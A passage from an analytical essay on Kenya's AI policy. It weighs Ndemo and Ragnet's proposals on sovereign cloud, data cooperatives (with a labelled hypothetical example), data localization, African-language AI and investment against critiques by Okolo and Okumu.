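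Some work to reduce this dependence has begun. In June 2026 three companies launched Servernah Cloud in a Nairobi data centre. Njaaga (2026), in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*, calls it Kenya's first sovereign-hosted cloud and AI platform. Africa still has only 2 percent of the world's data centres, according to Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*.

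A local data centre also needs imported chips. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jani (2026) uses research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes make a country more dependent. That could happen if Kenya bought equipment that only its foreign supplier could maintain.

To provide the staff, Ndemo and Ragnet want AI lessons from primary school through university, along with vocational training and programmes to narrow the gender gap. They also want universities to become research hubs that help start-ups and industry. School lessons will take years to produce staff, since a child who starts primary school in 2027 won't reach university until about 2039. Training adults is faster. Njaaga writes in *Why AI skills are becoming a new battleground for Kenya's tech industry* that students at JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, are already joining AI and coding programmes.

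### Data cooperatives: a hypothetical example

In a data cooperative, people pool their data, decide together who may use it and share the proceeds. Ndemo and Ragnet propose cooperatives in a single sentence without explaining how one would work, so an example may help. Kenyan lending apps already judge borrowers by their behavioural data, according to Brookings' *Shaping Africa's inclusive and trustworthy digital future*. The service and all the figures in the example below are invented.

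Suppose 10,000 farmers each borrow 20,000 shillings for a year through an app run by a foreign company. The company stores records of their payments, harvests and repayments on its own servers. It sells each farmer's credit score to banks for 200 shillings, earning 2 million shillings a year. The farmers get loans they might not get otherwise, but nobody pays them for their data, and they can't take their records to another lender.

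Now suppose the farmers form a cooperative that holds the records. It charges the company 50 shillings per score and forbids it to use the data for anything other than scoring. The company keeps 1.5 million shillings and the cooperative receives 500,000. If a secure server and a manager cost 300,000 a year, 200,000 remain, or 20 shillings (about 15 US cents) per farmer.

Hardly anyone would join the cooperative for a data payment of 20 shillings. It could do more for its members by opening their records to rival lenders. If competition lowered the interest rate by two percentage points, each farmer would save 400 shillings, twenty times the data payment. Bargaining power could therefore matter much more than the "fair value" for data that Ndemo and Ragnet emphasise.

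It could still fail if the company passes its new costs on to borrowers or turns to farmers outside the cooperative, or if farmers with poor repayment records refuse to share them.

ATPS's *Year of the African Sovereign Cloud* reports that governments and start-ups in Senegal and Ethiopia are creating data cooperatives, in which farmers contribute anonymised field data to predict yields and pests. Anonymised data is harder to use for credit, because a lender has to know whose record it is.

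### Keeping sensitive data in Kenya

Forcing the company in this example to move its servers to Nairobi by law would improve none of these figures, because data localization changes where data are stored but not who gets paid for them. It can make the data easier for Kenyan courts and regulators to reach, and harder for foreign governments. Ndemo and Ragnet call localizing sensitive data critical for national security, but they don't say whether a hospital could send a copy abroad with a patient's consent, or whether a foreign company's server in Nairobi would be acceptable.

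Under a strict rule, for example, Penda's AI Consult couldn't send patients' notes to a model running abroad. Penda could switch to one running in Kenya, because it designed the tool to work with any model, but a weaker model would probably catch fewer mistakes.

Localization also does little about the data shortage Ndemo complained of in his 2022 Business Daily column. GSMA's *Strengthening Kenya's Data Ecosystem for AI* (2026) still describes Kenyan data as fragmented, uneven in quality and often inaccessible. Localization fixes none of these problems, and it could stop a research team from combining cancer scans from several countries. It also fits badly with the single African data market that Ndemo and Thegeya proposed in 2023.

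Federated learning could reduce the conflict. Each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model, so the records stay at the hospital. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, recommends it as one of several techniques for places with limited infrastructure. Federated learning would still require computers and trained staff at every hospital.

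Local storage also carries a political risk. Tombe and Kilungu write that during Kenya's 2024 tax protests, networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images. They add that the government ordered an internet shutdown and was accused of making online critics disappear. Medical or bank records stored in Nairobi may be safer from foreign companies, but they are easier for the Kenyan authorities to reach. Localization would therefore need an independent regulator to protect people from their own government, so it matters more that Ndemo and Ragnet's sentence about the data protection commissioner is unclear.

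Their proposal for regional cooperation also conflicts with localization. Joint bargaining makes sense, because a technology company can ignore one country more easily than a bloc. But a shared data centre in Nairobi would hold Ugandan health records outside Uganda. This would be illegal if Uganda had the localization rule that Ndemo and Ragnet want for Kenya. To share the centre, the countries would have to count the whole region as home territory.

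Politics may be a bigger obstacle. At a meeting in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members signed a declaration on AI. Okolo warns that conflicts such as the one between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, both members of the East African Community, threaten this kind of cooperation.

### African languages and the "era of aid"

In his 2024 article on languages, Ndemo was more optimistic about AI. He wrote that many African children are taught in languages they aren't fluent in, which harms their results, and that many African languages are scarce online. AI could translate, recognise speech, and help create missing resources by interpreting handwritten records and local dialects. He acknowledged that such systems need a lot of data, which African languages often lack, and that users may not have reliable internet or devices.

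His only evidence that this works was an article on Medium about India. Later work in Kenya supports him better. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) presents a set of speech recordings in Kikuyu, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. Another team adapted an existing speech recognition model to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin (*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, 2026), but has so far reported only internal tests.

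Ndemo preferred EU investment to aid because, he said, aid had not met people's expectations. At a later summit he said, "The era of aid is over." According to Africa Political Outlook's *Meeting with H.E. Bitange Ndemo*, he urged Africa to draw on its own resources and its diaspora and to act as Europe's business partner.

Investment could work for Kikuyu, which has about 8 million speakers. Many of the continent's more than 2,000 languages have too few speakers to earn an investor a profit, and these will need public money or donations. Google, for example, is funding a research hub that aims to cover over 40 African languages, according to Tombe and Kilungu. That is about 2 percent of the total.

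Investors also usually want to own part of what they pay for, which is hard to reconcile with the domestic ownership that Ndemo and Ragnet called for a year later. A contract could give a European investor a share of the revenue but leave the recordings with a Kenyan university. Ndemo did not discuss such terms.

### Useful applications and oversold ones

In the newspaper column *Africa should stop chasing frontier AI*, the surgeon Okumu (2025) argues that Africa lacks the money and energy to compete over the largest models and doesn't need to. Okumu proposes that African countries first build medical and language datasets under their own rules, then use AI in areas such as health and farming, and finally export what works. A radiologist in a Kenyan referral hospital may have to read hundreds of scans a day, so software that finds the urgent ones would be more useful than a Kenyan ChatGPT.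 Okumu still wants foundational models for African languages, which he regards as infrastructure.

Ndemo and Ragnet would probably agree with nearly all of this. Okumu's main addition is the order in which to do the work, which their list of remedies lacks. But he expects a lot from small models that run on ordinary hardware, and Lelièvre and colleagues' results suggest that these models first need to get much better at Kiswahili.

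Okolo's objection to "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems, is harder to answer. Okolo notes that companies selling AI have an interest in promoting it. A document handed out at the Rwandan summit, in a session sponsored by Google and others, called AI the "Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa.

Ndemo never went that far, but his 2024 prediction of a "linguistic renaissance" through AI has some of the same optimism. A child who doesn't understand the language of her lessons may need a teacher who speaks her language more than she needs an app. The AI Consult trial is also a reason for caution, since better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients.

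Based on his texts, Ndemo could reply that broadband, better universities and vocational training would help Kenya even if AI disappointed. Okolo makes a similar point about investment in electricity, internet access and education. Ndemo and Ragnet also recognise that rural Kenyans are falling behind and that gender inequality holds back a domestic AI industry. The reply is weaker for data centres, which need money and electricity that clinics and schools could use. Ndemo and Ragnet don't say whether data centres or these services should come first.
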